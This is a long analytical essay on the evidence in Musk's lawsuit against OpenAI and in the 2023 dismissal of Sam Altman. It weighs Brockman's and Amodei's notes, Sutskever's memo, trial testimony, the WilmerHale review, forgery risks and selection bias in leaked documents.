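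Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion, misleading the jury or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it encourages a decision for a bad reason, such as dislike of a person. It is not unfair merely because it hurts one side's case, since most useful evidence does that.

OpenAI wanted to ask Musk about possible ketamine use, on the theory that it might have affected his memory of the 2017 talks. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that a memory lapse might be relevant but refused, because the defendants had no other evidence that he had used the drug or of how it would have affected him. She did allow questions about his trip to the Burning Man festival in 2017, since it was relevant to how much attention he was paying to the negotiations. She warned both sides that too much of this could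 become unfair.

She similarly allowed only part of the testimony of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk had hired. He could tell jurors that AI companies have "very strong incentives" to pursue AGI despite the risks, but he could not give his opinion on catastrophe, which drew on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction that he did not adopt as his own. The testimony about incentives was relevant, but it applied to every leading AI company, including Musk's, so it could not show what motivated Brockman or Altman in particular.

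Readers outside court can borrow from Rule 403 by asking whether a quotation changes their view of a decision or only of the person who made it. Unlike most insults in text messages, Brockman's question about reaching $1 billion bears on a decision, because he asked it while considering the terms of a for-profit company. The same test applies to accusers. Musk, who brought most of these documents into the open, was also competing with OpenAI through his own AI company, xAI. The judge let the defendants raise his role there because his credibility and "potential financial incentives" were directly in issue.

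### The January order

Before the trial, OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that the law allows only when no important fact is in real dispute. She had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, who opposed the request, and draw every justified inference for him. She then had to assess whether a reasonable jury could find in his favour, without deciding who was telling the truth. At trial, he would have had to convince the jurors that his account was more likely than not to be true.

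Her remark that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive was part of this exercise. It means that deception was one reasonable reading, though not necessarily the best one. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits, later wrote in *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) that she had "found sufficient evidence of possible fraud". That is accurate if "sufficient" means sufficient for a trial, but a reader could easily think she had found that fraud was likely.

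To prove fraud under California law, Musk had to show five things: a false statement or concealment, knowledge that it was false, intent to make him rely on it, reasonable reliance, and harm. A promise counts as a false statement if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it, so a private note about intentions can be important evidence. The notes were relevant mainly to what Brockman knew and intended. They didn't help show that Musk had relied on the assurances, and Musk's own testimony made that harder to prove.

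In his deposition, Musk said he "started to suspect that he was being swindled" in 2017. OpenAI argued that someone who suspects a swindle is not relying on the people he suspects. It also pointed out that Musk had given most of the money before anyone made the disputed statements. Gonzalez Rogers sent both issues to trial. She reasoned that suspicion is less than knowledge, that the others had reassured Musk after he voiced his doubts, and that he kept contributing until September 2020. The timing of the statements could affect his damages or his deadline for suing, but not whether the statements could count as fraud.

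The claim for breach of charitable trust concerned Musk's intentions as a donor. A charitable trust exists when a donor shows that he means to create one for a charitable purpose. Musk said he gave on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI said he gave for its general purposes. The judge found a real dispute about this too. To resolve it, jurors would have needed evidence of what Musk meant when he gave the money, which Brockman's thoughts about becoming rich would not have provided.

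In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers agreed to seal the material the parties wanted kept confidential, partly because much of it was irrelevant to the requests before her. She said she would reconsider if the parties used the same documents as trial exhibits.

### The fraud claims and Brockman's testimony

Musk dropped his claims of fraud and constructive fraud just before the trial. (Constructive fraud is concealment by someone who owes another person a special duty of trust, whether or not they intend to deceive.) The judge agreed to dismiss both claims, so the court never ruled on their merits. Fortune (2026) reported that this left two claims, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, for a jury whose verdict would not bind the judge.

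In the filing quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, Musk's lawyers said he wanted to "streamline the case" and focus on keeping OpenAI to its charitable mission. The blog adds a practical reason. Musk had stopped seeking compensation for himself and wanted the money returned to the nonprofit, and the judge had ruled that he therefore could not seek punitive damages. Fraud is difficult to prove, and after that ruling Musk had much less to gain from proving it. Dropping the fraud claim is therefore poor evidence that his lawyers had lost confidence in Brockman's notes. However, it was the claim that most directly required jurors to decide whether Brockman had meant to deceive anyone.

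The notes remained important at trial because they affected whether jurors would believe the founders. Bloomberg Law reported that Gonzalez Rogers said the outcome, as in many trials, would depend on whom the jurors believed. According to Yuan, Brockman defended the private reservations he had recorded about moving from a nonprofit to a for-profit. Lopatto reported that Brockman also told jurors that "steal the non-profit" meant removing Musk from the board and that the remark about making money reflected disappointing fundraising.

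Musk's lawyer Molo used the entries to challenge this. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes him pressing Brockman on the passage where he called a conversion without Musk "morally bankrupt". A cross-examiner can gain a good deal by getting the author of a note to offer an explanation that its words don't support, even without proving what the note means.

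Brockman's explanation of the "steal" passage covers only part of it. Removing Musk from the board fits "without him", but Brockman also wrote "to convert to a b-corp", so the wrong he had in mind included changing what OpenAI was. His explanation of the money line is more plausible than it may have sounded in court, since he wrote the line beside a suggestion that they "flip to a for profit", which people who can't raise enough in donations might well consider. It still doesn't explain why he found the prospect of billions "nice".

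In closing arguments, both sides asked jurors to judge the witnesses. Molo told them that if they could not trust Altman, the defendants "cannot win", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, replied that no document supported Musk and that "all the documents" supported Altman. That claim was too strong, because neither Brockman's admission about honesty nor Altman's message that investors "should never expect a profit" supports the defendants' account. Musk's written reply that he would stop funding a startup he was getting nothing from also supports at least part of his story.

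### The verdict and what it left open

On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. That was the first question on the verdict form, and they did not answer the rest. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the verdict was only advisory but that Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason.

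Musk had sued on August 5, 2024. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so he needed to show that he had not discovered the facts, and had no good reason to, before August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. He said he learned the truth only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. OpenAI argued that he had stopped his direct donations in 2017 and that its for-profit company had been public knowledge since 2019.

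Brockman's notes were nearly useless on this question because Musk first obtained them through the lawsuit, so they could not show what he knew years earlier. The relevant documents were those Musk had received or written. In March 2019, after press reports about OpenAI LP, Musk asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". In September 2020, he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him little about the profit cap or the transfer of its staff and technology. The jurors gave no reasons, so we don't know which documents persuaded them.

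The lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters that the decision was "substantive", that the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "not facts", and that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Molo said there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Molo was right, and the jurors also made no finding about why Musk sued. But Musk's description of the verdict as a "calendar technicality" is too dismissive, because the jurors decided that he knew enough, or should have known enough, to sue earlier. Their decision is some evidence that an attentive donor could have seen the move to a for-profit by 2021, but it has almost no bearing on whether the founders were honest with Musk in the autumn of 2017.

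Even a verdict on the two remaining claims might have left the founders' motives unresolved. Jurors could have found that OpenAI broke the conditions of Musk's gifts without deciding whether Brockman wanted money, computers or freedom from Musk. They could also have found that the gifts had no conditions, even if they thought Brockman was greedy.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. A headline in The Decoder (2026) described him as already appealing, but the article reported only that he had announced an appeal. Gonzalez Rogers said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, and Fortune (2026) reported that she suggested an appeal might be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when a person should have discovered something is largely a question of fact. If Musk won on that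 point, his claims would probably go to further proceedings, since no court has yet decided them.

It is unclear whether Musk had filed an appeal by late 2026. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims remained in the trial court, which can delay an appeal because a party must usually wait for a final judgment on all the claims unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them. In *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, Swift (2026) expected the trial testimony about fierce competition among AI companies to make the antitrust claims harder to prove. On July 1, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate all claims that had no final judgment, including these, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). A settlement would make it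 less likely that any court will rule on why OpenAI's founders changed its structure.

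## Leaked and second-hand documents about the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman

Musk's lawyers could question Brockman about his notes, and OpenAI's lawyers could object to how Musk's side used them. Readers have had much less help of this kind in judging the documents about Altman's dismissal. Most of what they can see comes from extracts of one deposition and from the April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which quoted documents that few outsiders had read.

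The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned five days later under a reshaped board. The directors may have acted out of concern about safety or Altman's honesty, or as part of a struggle for control of OpenAI. Their motive matters because this was the only time the nonprofit used its strongest power over the business.

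### How Sutskever's memo became public

Sutskever was both chief scientist and a director in 2023. In a deposition on October 1, 2025, he said he had been discussing Altman with the three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo. One or all of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support what he had been saying. He wrote a 52-page memo and sent it only to the three of them. Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

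Sutskever wrote the memo at the directors' request, after telling them what he thought of Altman, and he believed they should dismiss him. He was making a case, so he had little reason to include occasions when Altman was straightforward. But his readers could question the staff he named, and he testified that he had been "pretty careful". Brockman's notes are less likely to be one-sided, because he wasn't trying to persuade anyone, but he also had less reason to be careful, because nobody was going to check them.

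Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. Copies survived, and Musk's lawyers showed him one at the deposition, where he confirmed that he had written it. He also confirmed its opening line, that "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Few leaked documents are authenticated this well, but readers still have to take Sutskever's word that the lawyers' copy was the version he sent.

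Accounts differ on the length of Sutskever's memo about Altman. It was 52 pages in the deposition, but Mowshowitz, summarising the New Yorker article, describes seventy pages of Slack messages about why Altman and Brockman should not run OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman, so the seventy pages are probably both memos together. That would make the Brockman memo about 18 pages, though nobody seems to have confirmed this.

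Nobody appears to have published either memo in full. Farrow said in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, that the memos had never been public and "are now in there", meaning in his article with Marantz. But the article only quotes from them, and Mowshowitz regretted that he could not read the original. Outsiders can't check the text around a quoted line, although they eventually could for parts of Brockman's notes.

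### What Sutskever had seen for himself

Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. He also explained where several of his claims came from when OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned him.

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | What he had checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own dealings with Altman, at least in part | He was one of the two people involved |
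| Altman misreported the views of Jason Kwon, a company lawyer, on a safety review | Murati, with screenshots | He did not speak to Kwon |
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating a conversation with the executive Brad Lightcap | He did not speak to Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |

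Only the claim about Pachocki rests on Sutskever's own experience, and even there "lying" is his interpretation. A manager who tells two people different things may be deceiving one of them, but he may also have changed his mind or be trying to avoid an argument.

The claim about Y Combinator is much weaker. Sutskever heard it from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he wrote it down for the directors without asking anyone at Y Combinator. Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him, according to Tech Brew. Paul Graham, who co-founded the firm, disputed the New Yorker's account of the departure, though Mowshowitz thinks Graham's denial doesn't contradict what the magazine printed. Someone could truthfully deny that Altman was fired even if he was pushed out.

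Sutskever acknowledged the weakness. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said that it "didn't occur" to him and that he had fully believed Murati. He said he had thought at the time that he knew whether Altman had wanted a model to skip its safety review, but later realised he did not. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". He did not retract the memo, however, and told Eddy he had since learned no facts that changed his view.

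In the memo, he had suggested that the directors talk to other people, including the research leaders Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He testified that he did not know whether anyone had followed up. He also called the process that led to the dismissal "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

These gaps weaken the memo much more as proof that Altman lied than as evidence of the board's motive. One of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman had written the memo, and the other three had received it. If they believed it, it helps explain their votes even where it was wrong. But even if every claim in it were true, the directors could have acted for some other reason. People who argue about the memo's reliability often treat whether Altman lied and why the board dismissed him as one question.

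### Murati, Toner and McCauley under oath

At the trial in May 2026, jurors watched a video in which Murati described one of these episodes firsthand. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026), she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department did not think a new model needed to go before the deployment safety board, the internal group that reviewed models before release. She asked Kwon, and found that what he was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". This is almost certainly the incident that Sutskever put under a heading about lying to Murati.

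Murati's testimony to jurors in 2026 strengthens the claim because she gave it under oath and described a check she had made herself. It does not add a second source, since Sutskever also got the claim from her in 2023. The agreement between the two accounts shows mainly that he reported her correctly. Kwon would be an independent witness to half of the claim, but only Altman can say whether he had misunderstood Kwon.

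Murati also testified about Altman more generally, and Bensinger and Babu (2026), reporting for Reuters, quote her concern that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". This matches what Sutskever said about Pachocki, and the two accounts are independent here because each witness was describing their own dealings.

Reporters disagree about another of Murati's remarks. In Reuters, Bensinger and Babu report that she described Altman as "creating chaos", while Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) says she was describing Musk. The Reuters version is much more likely to be correct, because Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, after Musk had left the board, and Reuters quotes the words as part of a longer complaint about Altman. Someone who had read only the Bloomberg article would have counted the remark as evidence against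 Musk instead of Altman.

Murati's conduct in 2023 complicates her evidence. She supplied the screenshots, became interim chief executive when the board dismissed Altman, and then worked to bring him back. In June 2026, according to 凤凰网科技, she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't. Toner testified that Murati had been watching to see how events would turn out without realising that she was the one deciding them. The complaint could still be true, since a person can distrust her boss and also fear what will happen to the company without him. She repeated it under oath more than two years later, when she no longer worked for him, although by then she was running her own AI company.

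Toner gave the fullest explanation of the decision. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She also said that one starting point was Sutskever approaching her with his concerns. Her testimony is first-hand evidence of why she voted as she did, but her account of what Altman had done to his executives must come partly from Sutskever, and through him from Murati.

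McCauley described "buckets of concerns", according to Piedmont Exedra: resistance to oversight, lies, and worries senior leaders were bringing to the board. The last again overlaps with the memo. But she also had a source independent of Sutskever. According to the New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes, an employee asked her as she left a board meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing the board. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

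This is the best-supported of these episodes because it doesn't depend on Murati's screenshots and the directors were present for the omission. It still doesn't prove that Altman lied, since he could have left the matter out either because he thought it minor or because he didn't want the board to ask about it.

At the trial, Sutskever confirmed that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The headline's claim about gathering proof is doubtful, because the same report also describes him as *thinking* about removing Altman for at least a year. Bloomberg mentions only the thinking. So does the deposition, where Sutskever rejected even the word "planning" because a removal had not seemed feasible. Spending a year secretly compiling a file would suggest that he was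 plotting, but by his own account he was uneasy for a long time and then wrote a memo because somebody asked for it.

He had unusual reasons to play the matter down. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, he guessed in his deposition that the company was paying his lawyers, and he had signed the letter calling for Altman's return. The accusation against Altman deserves some extra weight because he stood by it despite these interests, although he too now runs a competing company.

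Ortutay and O'Brien report that Altman rejected this portrayal, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo said that people he had done business with called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that. These general answers are consistent with both innocence and guilt, and they don't establish what he said to Murati about the safety review.

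### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's new directors had the law firm WilmerHale investigate the dismissal, and the company published a short summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because it was concerned about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They thought the board was entitled to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. The judge in Musk's lawsuit later kept most of the subject from the jury.

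The summary matches Toner and McCauley's account that the directors had stopped believing Altman. This agreement is useful because OpenAI had just reinstated him and had little to gain from conceding the point. But it isn't wholly independent, since WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever and examined the same events.

The review's conclusion about safety deserves more suspicion. OpenAI sells its models to businesses, so it had an obvious interest in telling them that the dispute was not about dangerous products. Tech Brew notes that the review produced no written report, so readers can't test the conclusion. Farrow and Marantz reported that the inquiry focused on narrow questions of possible illegality. Altman told them he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on it, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".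 In his deposition, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of the two directors in charge, Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, but he had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

Even if the summary is accurate, it separates honesty from safety, and the directors had reason to connect them. If Altman misreported a lawyer's view about a safety review, that is a matter of both. McCauley testified that she had thought the nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors, but it needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed. Part-time directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them have no real control over the company, even if they have the formal power to overrule him.

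The evidence of a struggle for control is mostly about timing. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and a series of departures created that majority. This explains why the board acted in November 2023 and not earlier, but not why Sutskever wanted Altman gone.

In October 2023 Toner published a paper that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and supported the idea at least once. If she knew this, she had a personal reason to act against Altman first. The discussion of her removal would also have been a fair example of the resistance to oversight that she complained about.

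Eddy also explored whether the directors wanted to hand OpenAI to Anthropic. She asked Sutskever about family ties between Anthropic's founders and a funder Toner had once worked with, and about a proposal that Anthropic merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He confirmed the proposal and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. But he placed it on the weekend after the dismissal, when the board urgently needed someone to run the company, and he didn't know which side had called the other. He was "very unhappy" about it. The talks, which he said were extremely brief, are poor evidence that the directors had such a plan before the vote.

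Loss of trust is the motive with the most support. Toner and McCauley testified to it under oath, Sutskever wrote it down beforehand, the board gave it as its reason on the day, and OpenAI accepted it in its own summary. For at least some directors, safety was probably a large part of why the loss of trust seemed intolerable. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this would be consistent with its mission, which he disagreed with. Directors who differed that much about what the mission required may not all have had the same reason for their vote.

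### Dario Amodei's notes

Farrow and Marantz also used more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI until he left in 2020 to found Anthropic. The notes are mostly evidence about OpenAI's earlier years. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) mentions them together with Sutskever's memos, then reports that some board members saw "the documents" as proof that they could not trust Altman. But only the memos are known to have gone to the board, so citing Amodei's notes as a reason for the dismissal requires showing that a director had read them.

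The most important passage for OpenAI's governance concerns the 2019 Microsoft deal. Amodei had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands. At the top was the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and help it instead. Altman agreed. That June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, which could have made the promise impossible to keep. By Amodei's account, Altman denied the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud to him, and a colleague had to confirm it. Altman told the magazine he did not remember this.

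The contract can settle whether the provision existed, which matters far more than the quarrel over it. If it did, OpenAI had given an investor a veto over its best-known safety commitment within months of adopting a structure meant to protect the mission. The date fits, since Microsoft invested that July. Amodei's comment that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed" reflects his anger rather than the extent of the damage.

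Amodei took the notes while he worked at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed, so he can't have been trying to win customers from a competitor. But he had other interests at the time. According to Sutskever's memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever testified that his overall sense was that these conditions were unfair. When Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", he was involved in a dispute over who would run OpenAI, much as Brockman was when he wrote about Musk.

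The rivalry matters much more to the notes' release. They appeared in April 2026, three weeks before the trial, while both companies were preparing to go public. Whether or not Amodei had any part in the release, a story about Altman's dishonesty was more useful to Anthropic then than at almost any earlier time. The timing is a reason to ask which of the 200 pages the reporters received and which they quoted, but not to suspect that anyone altered them.

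One dispute in the article is over whether notes or minutes correctly record a board vote. While OpenAI was creating its capped-profit company, Holden Karnofsky, a director and Amodei's brother-in-law, objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it. The magazine reported that the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent, after a lawyer warned that a dissent might invite an investigation. OpenAI replied by supplying the minutes and saying that several employees remembered him abstaining.

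The minutes can't disprove a claim that they are inaccurate. The employees' memories are better evidence, though the vote was about seven years earlier and OpenAI chose which employees to cite. Karnofsky's own account of how he voted would be better evidence than either. If the notes are right, at least one director thought in 2019 that the new structure was unfair to the charity, and the official record concealed this.

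### Checking leaked papers when forgery is cheap

Reporters who receive a leaked document normally try to trace where it has been, ask people who wrote or received it whether it is real, compare it with records from other sources, and put its contents to the person accused in it. Farrow told WNYC Studios that he and Marantz had interviewed more than a hundred people and had spoken to Altman more than a dozen times by the end of fact-checking. They also said that their year of reporting had turned up no "smoking gun", only an accumulation of smaller episodes.

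The hundred interviews are not all independent confirmations, because many of the interviewees worked together and had been discussing Altman with one another for years. The summaries in Tech Brew and Semafor add no confirmation, since both took their facts from the magazine.

Altman's replies are more useful for checking the documents' claims than the number of sources is. Amodei wrote that Altman had accused him and his sister Daniela, another OpenAI executive, of plotting a coup. Altman answered that this was not quite his recollection and that he had accused them only of "political behavior". His answer confirmed that the confrontation took place and left only the wording of the accusation in dispute. When he says he does not remember, as he did about the Microsoft provision, his reply does little to confirm or refute the claim.

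The "countries plan" is a harder case. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI at the time, told the magazine that its leaders had considered getting governments to bid against one another for AGI. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that Brockman wanted to create "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation had to fund the lab. Brockman says he was not serious. Hedley now campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring and Clark co-founded Anthropic, so neither is neutral. But the reporters also had documents from the time, which make the two critics' accounts much harder to dismiss. Executives had also raised the idea with at least one potential donor, which they probably would not have done if it were a joke.

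AI has made long internal documents easier to fake. A single Slack message was always easy to forge, but producing 200 pages in one person's style, with consistent dates and believable office quarrels, used to take months and a detailed knowledge of the company. A language model can now do most of that work in an afternoon. Length, style and a convincing tone are therefore much weaker signs of authenticity than they were, as is agreement with facts that are already public. Sutskever's line about a "consistent pattern of lying" was known from his deposition months before the New Yorker article appeared, so a forger could have copied it. A detail that nobody outside the company knew, and that a reporter later confirms from a separate record, is much better evidence.

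In September 2025, a judge in Alameda County, California, dismissed a housing case after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted an AI-generated video of a witness.

When everyone knows that documents are easy to fake, a guilty person can also dismiss a real one as fake and be believed. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea on more than 15,000 American adults in a study published in the 2025 volume of the American Political Science Review. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly not when they had seen it on video. Internal documents are nearly all text, so they are the kind of evidence that false denials damage most.

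The committee that drafts the US federal rules of evidence considered both dangers in 2025. Under a proposal it held in reserve, a party could not challenge an exhibit just by calling it a deepfake. The party would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find that the exhibit was an AI fabrication. Only then would the other side have to prove that it was more likely real than not. Readers can likewise ask a company that disowns a leaked memo for evidence that it is fake, since the company usually holds the originals. OpenAI could search its own Slack records for the messages in Sutskever's screenshots, and publishing the results would make a denial much more credible.

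Altman and OpenAI have disputed what many of these documents mean, and Altman has said he doesn't remember some of the events in them, but neither is known to have called the memos or the notes forgeries. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email, so if he hadn't testified that he wrote it, anyone could have claimed that the surviving copies were fakes.

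## Which documents are missing and what that does to comparisons between companies

Sutskever's memo about Altman reached a courtroom because copies of a disappearing email happened to survive. Most of what OpenAI's leaders wrote about its structure is not public, and what is public is distorted by a selection effect, which means that documents survived, or somebody chose them, for reasons connected with their contents. The missing documents make OpenAI look better than it was in some cases and worse in others.

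### How papers go missing

People often settle sensitive matters by phone or in person. Readers know what Musk said about a "philanthropic endeavor" on the September 2017 call only because someone took notes. Gaps in the record usually make careful people look better. Brockman wrote down his doubts, and lawyers and journalists have since gone through them line by line. Nobody has produced comparable writing by Altman, who may have had the same doubts, worse ones or none. A comparison of the two men's honesty based on the damaging lines each left behind would partly reflect how much each wrote down.

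Deletion also tends to make a company look better, because people who delete selectively get rid of what worries them. Automatic deletion is more neutral, since it destroys dull messages along with damaging ones, but employees can make it selective by moving awkward conversations to a channel where messages are set to disappear. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which its system erased after 24 hours. The case was about Google's app store, but Google also owns DeepMind, and someone who sued over DeepMind might find fewer candid messages than Musk's lawyers found at OpenAI.

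Discovery brings out only material that bears on the claims in a lawsuit. Musk sued over a charity's promises, so his lawyers wanted papers about legal forms, money and control, and had little reason to ask for an ordinary week's email about research. Readers of these documents will probably overestimate how much time the founders spent thinking about money. Lawyers also argue about the limits during questioning. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever how the board had prepared to dismiss Altman in 2023, Sutskever's lawyer objected that a magistrate judge had ruled only the dismissal relevant, not the process that led to it. Eddy disagreed and kept asking, but she was running out of time because Sutskever's side would not make him available for more than seven hours.

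Lawyer-client privilege lets people withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice, and it probably causes the most serious gap in the evidence in a dispute about governance. Lawyers help design governance structures, so many of the frankest explanations of why OpenAI chose a particular structure are likely to be in messages to and from lawyers. For example, the legal advice OpenAI received before Altman wrote to Microsoft about "private benefit risk" in 2022 would help to show whether he was passing on a lawyer's warning.

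A company can waive privilege over legal advice that helps it and withhold advice that hurts it, so the privileged documents it publishes will tend to favour it. Courts limit this by refusing to let a company rely on favourable advice while it hides the rest. Musk raised a similar objection to WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal, complaining of "selective privilege disclosures". Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California kept the review's findings out of the trial, though she gave other reasons in her pretrial order.

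Privilege can even hide who has a document. At Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked who had copies of the memo about Brockman. Sutskever said "various lawyers" did. His lawyer then told him not to reveal anything he had learned from his lawyers about who else might have one.

Sealing keeps a document from the public after both sides have read it. Companies mostly request it to protect prices, technical plans and personal details, so it can hide the ordinary business reasons for a decision while leaving personal remarks public. If a judge seals a lab's budget but not its founders' messages, readers learn that a founder wanted to be rich but not what the lab had to pay for computers that year. Judge Gonzalez Rogers became stricter about sealing as the trial approached. In January 2026 she sealed what the parties asked her to, but in March she refused most of the sealing requests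 that came with Musk's motion about his private life and let him black out only one sentence.

Lawyers and reporters then choose what to quote, and both prefer extreme passages. A reporter with room for one line from Brockman's notes will pick the one about billions over one about fundraising, which makes Brockman look greedier than a random page would.

Losses at the start of the process mostly remove the worst material, because careful people don't write it down, or they delete it or send it to a lawyer, while losses at the end mostly remove dull material. OpenAI's public record is therefore likely to be worse than the average page in its files but better than the worst one.

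### How much one damaging line is worth

Lawyers can find a damaging line in almost anyone's private notes if they have enough of them to search. The numbers in the following calculation are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose 1% of an honest founder's notes sound damaging and 5% of a dishonest founder's do. A note drawn at random is five times as likely to sound damaging if the founder is dishonest, so a note that does favours dishonesty by 5 to 1.

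Lawyers, however, read all the notes and quote the worst rather than drawing one at random. Suppose each founder left 300 notes. If each of the honest founder's notes has a 99% chance of being harmless, the chance that all 300 are harmless is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the lawyers have about a 95% chance of finding at least one damaging line. For the dishonest founder, the chance is nearly 100%. Lawyers are therefore only about 1.05 times as likely to find a damaging line if the founder is dishonest, so finding one is almost no evidence of dishonesty.

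| What a reader learns | Chance if honest | Chance if dishonest | What it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One note drawn at random is damaging | 1% | 5% | Dishonesty, 5 to 1 |
| At least one of 300 notes is damaging | 95% | Nearly 100% | Dishonesty, 1.05 to 1 |
| At least five of 300 are damaging | 18% | Over 99.9% | Dishonesty, about 5 to 1 |
| Exactly three of 300 are damaging | 23% | About 1 in 7,000 | Honesty, about 1,700 to 1 |
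| Exactly 15 of 300 are damaging | Less than 1 in a million | 11% | Dishonesty, about 240,000 to 1 |

Readers could correct for this if they knew how many notes there are and how many are damaging, because the rate of damaging notes is very informative. The lower rows of the table show that, with these numbers, seven damaging notes would favour honesty by a little over 2 to 1, and eight would favour dishonesty by about as much. A full release of the notes would let anyone count them. Short of that, Musk's lawyers or OpenAI's could report how many entries they had and how many mentioned money or deceiving Musk, without publishing anything private.

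The very large odds in the last two rows depend on treating each note as independent. Real notes cluster, because someone who is angry one day is often still angry the next. Brockman wrote several of his most damaging lines in a single entry on November 6, 2017, and counting them separately would exaggerate how often he had such thoughts.

The calculation also assumes that all damaging lines are equally strong evidence, but a line that honest people almost never write remains much stronger evidence even when lawyers have searched for it. Suppose an honest founder would write a certain kind of admission in one note in 10,000, and a dishonest founder in one in 100. Lawyers searching 300 notes would find such an admission about 3% of the time with the honest founder and 95% of the time with the dishonest one, so finding one would still favour dishonesty by about 32 to 1. Plenty of honest people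 have wondered in private how they might get rich, so Brockman's question about $1 billion loses most of its value as evidence because lawyers went looking for it. Far fewer would write that they had not been honest with a donor, so that line remains much stronger evidence, although it may have been a prediction and not a confession.

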